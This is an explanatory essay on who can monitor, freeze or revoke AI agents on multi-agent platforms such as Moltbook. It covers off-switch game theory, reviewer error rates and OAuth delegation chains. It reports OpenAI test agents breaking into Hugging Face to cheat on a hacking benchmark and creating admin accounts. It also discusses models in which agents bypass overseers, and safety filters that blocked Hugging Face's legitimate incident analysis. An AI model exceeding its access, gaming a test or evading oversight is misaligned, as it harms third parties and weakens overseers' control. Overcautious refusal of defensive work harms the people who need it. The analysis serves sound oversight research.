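# Limits on the Power to Intervene in Multi-Agent Platforms

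## What is an agent platform, and who can intervene in it?

An agent platform is an online service on which AI agents belonging to different people and firms interact. The agents may trade, negotiate, hand each other work or exchange messages, while the service's operator sets the rules and controls access. The operator can also slow, freeze, alter or remove other people's agents. The companies that build the AI models, government regulators, and councils that users elect can do this too, to varying degrees. These powers are useful when an agent runs a scam or floods a market with orders, but they can also hurt an owner who did nothing wrong, and some can be used without the owner ever finding out.

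An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little step-by-step instruction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A large language model plans how to make progress on a task. Surrounding software turns the plan into an action, such as sending a message or running a program, and feeds the result back to the model, which plans again. By this definition, a program that sends one question to a model and prints one answer is not an agent, because it has no loop.

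An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal gives the agent delegated authority, which is permission to act within a set scope and period. The agent may pass part of that permission on to other agents.

An agent platform must include agents that serve different principals. A software company might run one agent that plans, a second that writes code and a third that reviews it, but all three serve the same goal. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, contrast such a team with a trading agent that seeks its own profit whatever the market's operator would prefer. They add that agents with separate goals form something like a society only if they share rules about what an agent may do, what it can see, how disputes are resolved and what follows a violation. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*,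 similarly distinguish closed systems, where one set of controls reaches every agent, from open ones, where agents from many developers meet. An agent platform has features of both, since its agents come from outside but one operator runs the platform.

A small recent example is a chatroom that ran during a dinner party. In September 2026 Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor, hosted 22 founders and investors at a New York restaurant while 14 of their agents talked online. According to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*, she limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and allowed agents to share only what their owners had cleared. Chang was the operator and her guests were principals, and she was also a principal because her own agent opened the conversation. That overlap matters little at a dinner, but in a marketplace the operator would be enforcing rules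 on agents that compete with its own.

### Moltbook

The best-known agent platform is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Humans may read it, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for setting up a personal agent and connecting it to email, calendars and files.

Moltbook's ownership figures became known because researchers at the security company Wiz found a database that the site had left open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents the site advertised, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook had no rate limit on registration and no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so activity is a better measure than registration. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted roughly 185,000 active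 agents, which had written more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

The open database also showed how much power a platform's operator has. Anyone with the key could read 4,060 private conversations between agents, take over any agent's account and rewrite any post on the site. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported the flaw on 31 January. Moltbook's operators had the same powers, and would still have had them if the database had been secure.

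*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how independent the agents were. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular schedule, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while human prompting makes the intervals less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean, and treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, 26.5 percent fell in the autonomous range, 36.8 percent fell in the human one, and the rest were ambiguous. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced, which included a mock religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account.

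I would not lean hard on the exact percentages.

Three posts give only two intervals to measure. Regular timing is evidence of automation, but an automated account isn't necessarily independent, because anyone can write a script that posts at regular intervals on a human's instructions.

Moltbook's operator responded to the breach quickly, with measures that affected every agent. Wiz first contacted the operator at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and saw the first fix at 23:29 and the last at 01:00 the next morning. The operator also took the whole site offline for about 44 hours. (Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start date; the later date fits better with the restart on 3 February.) The operator reset every agent's access token, the string of characters that proves an agent's identity to the site, so each owner had to reconnect by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six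 hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had the irregular timing that Li associates with human prompting, compared with 36.9 percent overall. If Li's classification is roughly right, the reset mostly affected agents whose owners were not watching, even though it applied to all agents equally.

Meta now owns Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Meta announced the purchase on 10 March 2026 and took Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, into its AI division. Under the terms Meta introduced afterwards, agents have no legal standing on the site and users alone are responsible for what their agents do or fail to do, according to AI News' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. Users therefore have a strong interest in knowing when somebody else has changed what their agents do.

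### Who can intervene, and what each can reach

An oversight body is anyone with standing authority to monitor agents and intervene. An intervention is any act by such a body that changes what an agent can do or the effects of its actions. An override is an intervention that replaces or cancels a decision the agent or its principal has already made.

The platform operator has the widest view of activity on the platform, including messages, transactions, login times and which accounts share an owner, and it can act on all of these directly. It usually cannot see or change the instructions an owner has given, the agent's memory or the model behind it, because those are on the owner's computer or with another company. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that an agent compromised on the forum keeps whatever access it has to its owner's inbox and files. Banning the agent from Moltbook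 does not remove that access.

A model developer can intervene when an agent calls a model on the developer's servers. It can inspect the request, refuse it, or close the customer's account, which stops the agent wherever it depends on that model. The developer sees other agents' behaviour only as text in those requests. If the agent's owner runs a downloaded copy of an open model, the developer cannot see the requests or cut off access to the model.

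In *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, De Mooy (2026) cites Anthropic's dealings with OpenClaw as proof of how little a developer can do. Anthropic sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that the project change its name and drop any association with its model Claude. The project changed its name, the software kept spreading, and its creator went to OpenAI. But a dispute over a name is a poor test of a developer's power. Cutting off access to Claude would have been a far stronger step, at least against agents that relied on it.

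Regulators mostly see what companies disclose or what the law lets them demand. They act on companies through orders and penalties, and seldom intervene in an agent directly. A council that users elect or an operator appoints can hold a narrower power, such as approving or refusing an emergency freeze. Some blockchain networks already have councils like this. Such a council depends heavily on the operator for information, and often to carry out its decisions.

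An outside auditor is a borderline case because it is allowed to inspect a platform but normally can't intervene in it. Wiz wasn't even authorized to inspect Moltbook. It found the security hole within minutes of browsing, then had to send the maintainer a direct message on X and wait.

### The range of interventions

Interventions can be compared on four properties. Scope is who and what an intervention affects. Speed is the time from decision to effect. Visibility is whether the affected principal learns of it, and when; an intervention is hidden if nobody tells the principal at the time it takes effect. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the act and its consequences. The table lists interventions roughly from least to most forceful, and its entries describe typical cases.

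| Intervention | Scope | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | One agent to whole platform | Continuous | None without an announcement | Nothing to restore, though lost privacy stays lost |
| Warn | One agent or principal | Instant to send; the effect depends on the recipient | Full | Full |
| Slow down | One agent, or all under a general limit | Seconds | Low; resembles a busy server | Easy to lift; missed deals stay missed |
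| Reroute or alter output | One message or transaction upward | Seconds | Very low | Poor once others act on the result |
| Freeze | An agent, account or asset | Seconds | The stoppage shows; the reason may not | High, since the state stays intact, apart from lost time |
| Revoke credentials | One agent to all agents | Seconds | Shows at the next failed login | Moderate; owners may have to reconnect by hand |
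| Remove | An agent, or all of one principal's agents | Seconds to minutes | High once the owner looks | Partial; history and reputation may be gone |
| Cancel completed transactions | The parties and anyone who dealt with them later | Hours to days | High; balances change | Poor; later deals rest on the first |
| Halt the platform | Everyone | Minutes | Full | Service can resume; missed deadlines remain |

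Milder interventions can be harder to notice. Everybody notices a platform-wide halt, but a slight delay on one trader's orders, or a changed word in a message between two agents, can go unnoticed for months.

An operator's interventions are hard to see from outside, as an example from Moltbook shows. In *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame analyzed 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the sampled posts between June and September. Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, yet three of the accounts Exame examined posted about every three minutes. Exame could not establish whether they had permission or whether Moltbook had stopped applying the limit. An outsider would have just as much trouble telling whether an operator had tightened a limit for one account.

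Operators can also use the interventions in the middle of the table for reasons other than safety. Lee and colleagues suggest that an operator could use caps and priority queues to stop well-funded agents from taking every appointment slot, or delay the release of market positions to discourage herding. They also suggest that an operator who knows agents trust each other's recommendations could display more agent-written reviews to raise sales. Both uses change what agents see or when they are served, and the affected principal may be unable to tell them apart.

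An intervention that is easy to undo may become impossible to undo an hour later, because somebody has changed the permissions or another agent has already acted on the result. Wiz's researchers ran into this problem on a small scale when they changed a post on Moltbook to test whether outsiders could rewrite posts. Moltbook then rightly closed the security hole, so the researchers could no longer change the post back. Moltbook's team deleted the post a few hours later.

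### Oversight, control and the trouble with many owners

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, a word people often use for both watching a system and steering it. Control is operational and works before or during an action, through means such as a spending cap in the software or a person who can stop a payment before it leaves. Oversight works through policy and governance, or after the event through audits, appeals and incident reports. An oversight body in the sense used above may do both. For example, an operator exercises control when it freezes an account, and its board's review of last month's freezes is oversight.

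Oversight and control depend on each other. An alarm that flags strange behaviour is a form of preventive oversight, but it prevents nothing unless someone can then use a control to intervene. Manheim and Homewood conclude that all preventive oversight requires some control.

Control and oversight each have conditions that are hard to meet. Control needs either clear limits set in advance or a human who can judge in time. According to control theory, the controller must also know the system and get enough feedback from it. Oversight needs people who understand the system well enough to recognise a failure. A second reviewer can catch a colleague's slip, but more reviewers do not help with a kind of failure that none of them understands. Adding a person just to click "approve" meets neither set of conditions.

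All this is worse when many owners share one platform. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can act on the whole system. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can act on the whole system alone. The open internet has no central authority. An agent platform mostly resembles the shared environment, but its agents may also be working on the open internet at the same time.

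A platform's operator struggles to control the system because it does not know what is running on it. An agent's owner can swap the model, rewrite the instructions or add a tool overnight without telling anyone. There are also too many posts for staff to judge one at a time. By 31 January, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 a day by Li's count, or one every two seconds. The operator must therefore rely on automatic limits, which work only for harms that somebody has defined beforehand.

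The evidence needed for oversight is split among the owner, who knows the instructions, the operator, who has the messages, and the developer, who has the calls to its own model. De Mooy argues that no single company can see the whole and proposes shared monitoring by regulators or consortia, much as financial regulators watch for risks across many banks. Pooling the records would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but it would also put a great deal of private information in one place and would not by itself give anyone the ability to stop an agent.

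A company that wrongly freezes its own agent bears the loss itself, but when an operator wrongly freezes someone else's agent, the loss falls on another party, who may be a competitor or may be impossible to find. Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents at the start of October 2026, and Exame reported that only 214,000 of them had a verified link to a human. For more than nine in ten accounts, the operator has no confirmed person to warn before it acts or to hear from afterwards.

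## What goes wrong when overseers have too little power, or too much?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on the test.

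In the Hugging Face incident, one company suffered the harm, another could stop it, and neither had all the records. Agent platforms divide power and knowledge in much the same way, though Hugging Face isn't an agent platform in the sense used here, because the agents had no permission to be there.

### Who knew, and who could act

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual traffic inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the traffic to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found a more serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

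The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but nobody yet knew whose system it was.

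OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym, but they still did not connect it to the break-in. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

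Hugging Face could repair its own systems, but the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so only OpenAI could stop them. OpenAI took several attempts to do so. It ended the active tests shortly after investigating the 19 July alert, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it shut down one more copy from the same family, which staff had only just identified.

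The records were also split between the two companies. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged attack events, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the files they had saved. Matching the two sets of records took less than a day once OpenAI knew what to ask.

This is good evidence that a platform needs a fast way to reach whoever runs the agents attacking it and make them stop. It is weaker evidence that developers need more power, since OpenAI could have ended the test on 27 June and chose not to. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's finding that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

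OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and it has promised to clarify who may decide to pause, isolate, notify and restore. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but staff already had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before it.

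### How strong powers cause harm

Pausing when in doubt does less harm inside one company than on a platform, where much of the damage from a mistaken pause falls on other people.

A mistaken stop hindered Hugging Face's investigation of an attack against it. Its security team tried to analyse the logged events with leading AI models from other companies. According to The Record, the team complained that the models' safety filters, which were meant to hinder attackers, blocked the work.

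Blame can also fall on the wrong party. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face had to correct its account on 30 July to make clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. An overseer who could freeze every suspect on 16 July might well have frozen the maintainers too.

An overseer may have its own interests to protect. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its decision of 27 June, which falls outside that period, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it. A platform operator whose own agents compete with its customers' agents would have a stronger motive to choose which of its decisions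 outsiders examine.

Giving the power to a regulator instead creates a risk of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see this risk in the European Union's AI Act. The Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice that companies help to write, and they warn that this involvement could dilute the constraints on agents. Capture is worse when the regulator has strong powers, because it can use them against competitors of the companies it serves.

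Anyone who gains access to an operator's override can use it, so putting more controls in one place also lets an intruder do more from there. In their cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Moltbook's exposed database had likewise given strangers the operator's power over every account on the site.

Requiring a human to approve each intervention can fail as a safeguard if the approval becomes a formality. In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of this problem based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi and Singh (2026) call oversight "nominal" when a person has a pause button or an approval prompt but too little visibility or control to use it well.

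Just reading the record can take too long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at an ordinary speed. That would use up OpenAI's 30-minute window before the reader had checked anything.

Checking only an agent's result is quicker than checking its steps, but it misses a lot. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly's data to represent the whole group. The answer passed because that fly happened to be close to the average, and the researchers caught the error only when they went through the agent's steps. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones because people stop paying attention. The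 reviewer may then take the blame for a failure they had no real chance of preventing. Passi and Singh call this role a "moral crumple zone."

Their fieldwork covers people supervising agents in their own laboratory. A platform's reviewer would usually know less, because they can't see the owner's instructions.

### The off-switch game

How far an agent should defer to an overseer depends on how well the overseer judges. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this with a model of one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U, and the robot has only an estimate. The robot tries to do what is best for the human, and it has three options:

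- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then allows it, for U, or presses the switch, for 0.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That can't be lower than the average of U or lower than zero, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly gains.

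For example, suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −50, and one action in five is bad. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 on average. Switching off yields 0. Waiting for a decision from a human who never makes mistakes yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

The argument for deferring to a human weakens when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human. The human almost never errs when β is close to zero, and chooses almost at random when β is very large. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that if the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting for the human is best exactly when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). This range narrows as the agent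 becomes more confident (smaller σ) or the human more erratic (larger β), so the agent has less reason to defer.

Sometimes the agent should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

The model also assumes that the robot and the human want the same thing. An agent on a platform works for its owner, and the operator may want something else. Being unsure what its owner wants gives the agent no reason to let the operator use the switch, so the operator needs one that works without the agent's cooperation.

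### When is a fallible reviewer worth having?

An operator can use the same numbers to decide whether to review actions at all. Suppose a reviewer checks every action, blocking a share e of the good ones and approving the same share of the bad ones. If 20 percent of actions are bad, good actions gain 8 × (1 − e) and bad ones lose 10 × e, so review yields an average of 8 − 18e per action. A total halt yields 0, so even a rather poor reviewer is better than a halt, as long as e is below 8/18, or about 0.44.

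If only 2 percent of actions are bad, review yields 9.8 − 10.8e and leaving the agents alone yields 8.8, so review is better only if e is below 1/10.8, or about 0.09.

| Share of bad actions | Leave agents alone | Halt everything | Review, e = 0 | Review, e = 0.1 | Review, e = 0.3 | Review, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2 | 0 | 8 | 6.2 | 2.6 | −1 |
| 2% | 8.8 | 0 | 9.8 | 8.72 | 6.56 | 4.4 |

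A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten is therefore very useful on the first platform and slightly harmful on the second. About 84 percent of the actions this reviewer stops on the second platform are good ones, because good actions far outnumber bad ones there.

Review also takes time and money. On the second platform, even a perfect reviewer adds only 1 per action, so a review is a waste if the time and money it takes are worth more than 1. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes this point. An agent that consults its overseer about a good proposal loses some value even when the overseer agrees, and more when the overseer wrongly shuts the proposal down.

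Very large harms change the answer again. If 2 percent of actions are still bad but each causes a loss of 5,000, leaving the agents alone loses about 90 per action, and a total halt is much better. Review is better than a halt only if the reviewer errs less than about 9 percent of the time. An operator facing harms this large has good reason to halt the agents first, unless its reviewers are very accurate.

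The example's weakest assumption is its single error rate for good and bad actions. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human errs less when more is at stake. With β = 10 and the original payoffs, the human would block 27 percent of good actions but approve only 0.7 percent of bad ones. That seems right for someone who can see the stakes, but it overstates how well a platform reviewer would catch a competent scam, which looks like an ordinary sale.

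### Private information and other agents

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side know something the other doesn't. It keeps the shared goal and the rational human, and assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round.

In their main example, an agent has code for deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

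| Computer | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the human must decide without knowing the type of code. The human refuses on version 1.0, because the average payoff from running the code is negative, and agrees on version 2.0, because it is positive. The overall average is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent instead runs older code at once and asks only about newer code, the human answers as before and the average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

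An agent that shares the human's goal can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational overseer. If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer, but only partly closing the gap in knowledge doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information, or the agent less, makes the agent defer less often in the best joint strategy. Letting the two communicate a little can have the same effect.

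I don't think this justifies letting agents decide when to ignore an operator, because the operator cannot distinguish an agent that bypasses review for everyone's benefit from one that does so for its owner's. Instead, if there is time, an operator should try to learn what an agent and its owner know before stopping the agent.

Agents on a platform also react to each other. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it would rather wait for approval than act or switch itself off, and they ask whether corrigible agents stay corrigible when other agents are present. Their model has one human overseer and a payoff that everyone shares, though the agents may disagree about what it will be. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate.

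If the combined value of the agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, then any number of agents that would each wait on their own will also wait when they are in a group. This can fail when the actions affect each other's value, as in the paper's example of two advertising campaigns.

Each campaign has its own agent, and one manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to be worth −0.48. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 0.49 to it and launching is worth 0.48.

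With both campaigns in play, the first agent expects 0.39 if both wait and 0.41 if it launches while the other waits. If it launches, the second agent expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Both launching is the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises. The first agent then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited. Each launches because waiting would let the manager run the other campaign alone.

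The margins are tiny and depend on the agents' beliefs, so the example proves only that the problem can occur. But Agrawal and colleagues think it is common whenever the combined value differs from the sum of the separate values, as when agents compete for the same customers.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a starker case, in which two countries' AI systems respond to the same cyber threat. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each system expects the other to do. A freeze that visibly covers everyone may therefore meet less resistance than a freeze on one agent, whose rivals would carry on without it. This is an extrapolation, since Agrawal and colleagues leave settings with several principals to future work.

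### Three positions on how much power to give

Some people want overseers to have broad discretion so they can act on threats nobody foresaw. Gardhouse and colleagues come closest to taking this position for regulators. They argue that the AI Act treats an AI system as a fairly stable product, although agents adapt as they work, and that occasional oversight leaves regulators without suitable tools to intervene in agents' behavior.

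Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version, at the Wall Street Journal's offices, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. It would be hard to foresee all this in a list of prohibited acts. But they don't ask for unlimited power, and they distrust the discretion that the Act leaves to companies.

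Others would limit overseers' power with published rules. Passi and Singh fit this group because they call for access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. They also want organisations to give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Their best argument is that a person with formal power but poor information will make bad decisions and take the blame for them.

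The Hugging Face incident also supports having rules. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had discretion and used it to let the test run. OpenAI responded with a time limit, a default and a plan for written triggers based on severity. Rules like these can require an overseer to act as well as forbid it. They work less well in cases nobody foresaw, though a rule such as "pause if you can't explain it" covers many of these.

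A policy of minimal intervention would leave agents alone unless serious harm is clear. The best argument for it comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' toddler example, although they don't advocate the policy. An off switch makes things worse when the person holding it can't judge the situation. Garber and colleagues add a formal argument that an agent has no need to defer if it shares the human's goal and knows everything the human knows. But as far as the operator can tell, most agents on a platform meet neither condition. The case for minimal intervention is strongest for ordinary trades, where harm is rare and small, and weakest for harms like the break-in, where the victim could not stop the agents and their owner did not know.

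Much of this disagreement is about numbers that an operator could try to estimate. The operator can use past incidents to roughly estimate the share of bad actions and the harm each one does. The reviewer's error rate is harder to estimate, because no one sees whether a blocked action would have done harm. The operator can learn something about it by letting a random sample of low-risk flagged actions go ahead, or by having a second reviewer examine old stops using the owner's evidence. Only the second method is safe for the most dangerous actions, and it requires the owner to know that a stop took place.

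## How is authority delegated to agents, and can it be taken back?

An agent can pass some of its principal's authority on to other agents it hires. Suppose Ana asks an agent to book a holiday. Her agent hires a flight agent, which hires a payment agent to buy the ticket. Liu, Krishnan and Parecki (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, describe this kind of sequence, in which every link should respect what the user wanted and also limit what the next agent can do. Ana's chain might look like this:

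| Link | Permitted actions | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to holiday agent | Read her calendar; book flights and hotels | $2,000 | Friday, 18:00 |
| Holiday agent to flight agent | Book flights | $800 | Today, 18:00 |
| Flight agent to payment agent | Pay one named airline | $650 | Today, 10:15 |

Each limit in the table is at least as strict as the one above it, because authority may narrow along the chain but never widen. Security researchers call this rule attenuation. Ana allowed her own agent to book a hotel, but the payment agent can't book one because the flight agent never had that permission to pass on. The rule also limits the damage from a hijacked agent. Someone who takes over the payment agent can spend at most $650, with one airline, before 10:15.

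### How credentials carry authority

Agents prove their authority with credentials, which are usually small files with a digital signature that reveals any tampering. Most proposals build on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends OAuth 2.0 with three linked credentials. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent. The third, a delegation token signed by the user, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. It should also state when the permission expires or where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. If Ana's agent tries to buy a plane ticket, the airline can use the three credentials to confirm that the buyer is an AI agent acting for Ana and that she permitted the purchase.

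South and colleagues compare this with pasting a credit card number into the agent's instructions and telling it to stick to a budget, which leaves only the agent to enforce the limit. If the booking service stores the card and enforces the limit, even a confused or tricked agent can't overspend.

A user can limit the tasks an agent performs or the resources it can reach. Ordinary software can enforce a rule that a folder is read-only, but it can't easily check whether an agent is still "drafting a financial report". South and colleagues therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation. A user would write an instruction in plain language, an AI model would turn it into precise rules, and the user would check them. They leave open how reliably models translate the instructions, and they warn that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

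Existing standards do not enforce attenuation. Liu and colleagues point out that an OAuth extension for exchanging tokens can name every agent in a chain but doesn't record the limits that apply at each link. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a worse flaw, disclosed to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised agent can combine tokens from two separate delegations and receive a properly signed record of a chain that never existed.

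Two competing designs limit the authority an agent can pass on. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can create a token for the next agent without contacting a server, as long as the new token grants no more authority than its own. Anyone who has the original issuer's verification key can check the whole chain. In Sweeney's design, a server issues every token and confirms that it is narrower than the last. The server also keeps the user's real passwords and access tokens, uses them on the agent's behalf, and returns only the result. Niyikiza's tokens keep working when the server is down, while Sweeney's server can cut off an agent at once.

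### Agent identity standards are still drafts

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) asked companies how they use agents, which standards they follow, and how they identify, authorize and audit agents. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and the demonstration project expected to follow is still only planned.

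The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is further along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), written by a group that includes engineers from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, combines existing standards instead of inventing new ones. It gives every agent one unique identifier and credentials that expire. The language model inside the agent must never see those credentials, because a malicious message could make it reveal them. The paper also rejects permanent keys that work for anyone who holds a copy.

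An IETF working group has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and continues the work under a new name, but it is still a draft. The drafts by Sweeney, Niyikiza and Liu have less standing because no working group has adopted them. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on parts of the same problem. Two platforms that each follow "the standard" for agent delegation in 2026 may therefore be using different drafts and be unable to read each other's limits.

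### How quickly can an overseer revoke authority?

Revoking an agent's authority should also revoke any authority delegated through that agent. If Ana dismisses her holiday agent, the flight and payment agents should lose the authority they received through it. If the holiday agent dismisses only the flight agent, the holiday agent keeps its own authority. According to Sweeney, no existing standard can cancel a whole tree of delegations in under a second.

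This is harder when an agent has several customers. The payment agent might also work for Ben, who should not lose its services. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that revokes individual links in a chain of permission. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain remains valid. For this to work, the payment agent must identify the customer for each payment, and the service must check. Otherwise the agent could keep spending Ana's money under Ben's permission.

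Even a correct revocation may take time to work. Suppose credentials last 15 minutes, and services check only the signature and expiry time. If an operator revokes an agent just after it has renewed its credential, and the agent takes 20 actions a minute, it can take another 15 × 20 = 300 actions before the credential expires. If revocations come at random moments, the average is half that, or 150. Ten hired agents with equally fresh credentials could take another 3,000 between them.

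Long chains of delegation can lengthen the delay before a revocation takes full effect. Suppose the operator revokes an agent at 10:00, but its credential doesn't expire until 10:15. Just before then, the agent delegates to a second agent, whose credential lasts until 10:30, and that agent delegates to a third, whose credential lasts until 10:45. Niyikiza's draft addresses this by making each new token subject to its parent token's lifetime limit.

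An operator can shorten the delay by issuing shorter credentials, or remove it almost entirely by making services ask a central server before every action. For 1,000 agents that each take 20 actions a minute, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Most actions one agent can take after revocation | Server requests per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute credentials | 300 | 67 |
| 1-minute credentials | 20 | 1,000 |
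| Check at every action | None, except any already under way | 20,000 |

Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation because they are simpler to manage in large systems. That is reasonable for an agent that posts on a forum, where 300 extra posts are a nuisance, but a poor choice for one that makes payments. Their draft also supports live checks and lets services subscribe to notices that an agent's access has been revoked. At the rate in the example, an agent could take only two more actions if the notice arrived in six seconds. The draft requires a service that receives a notice to act on it without undue delay, but it doesn't require any service to subscribe.

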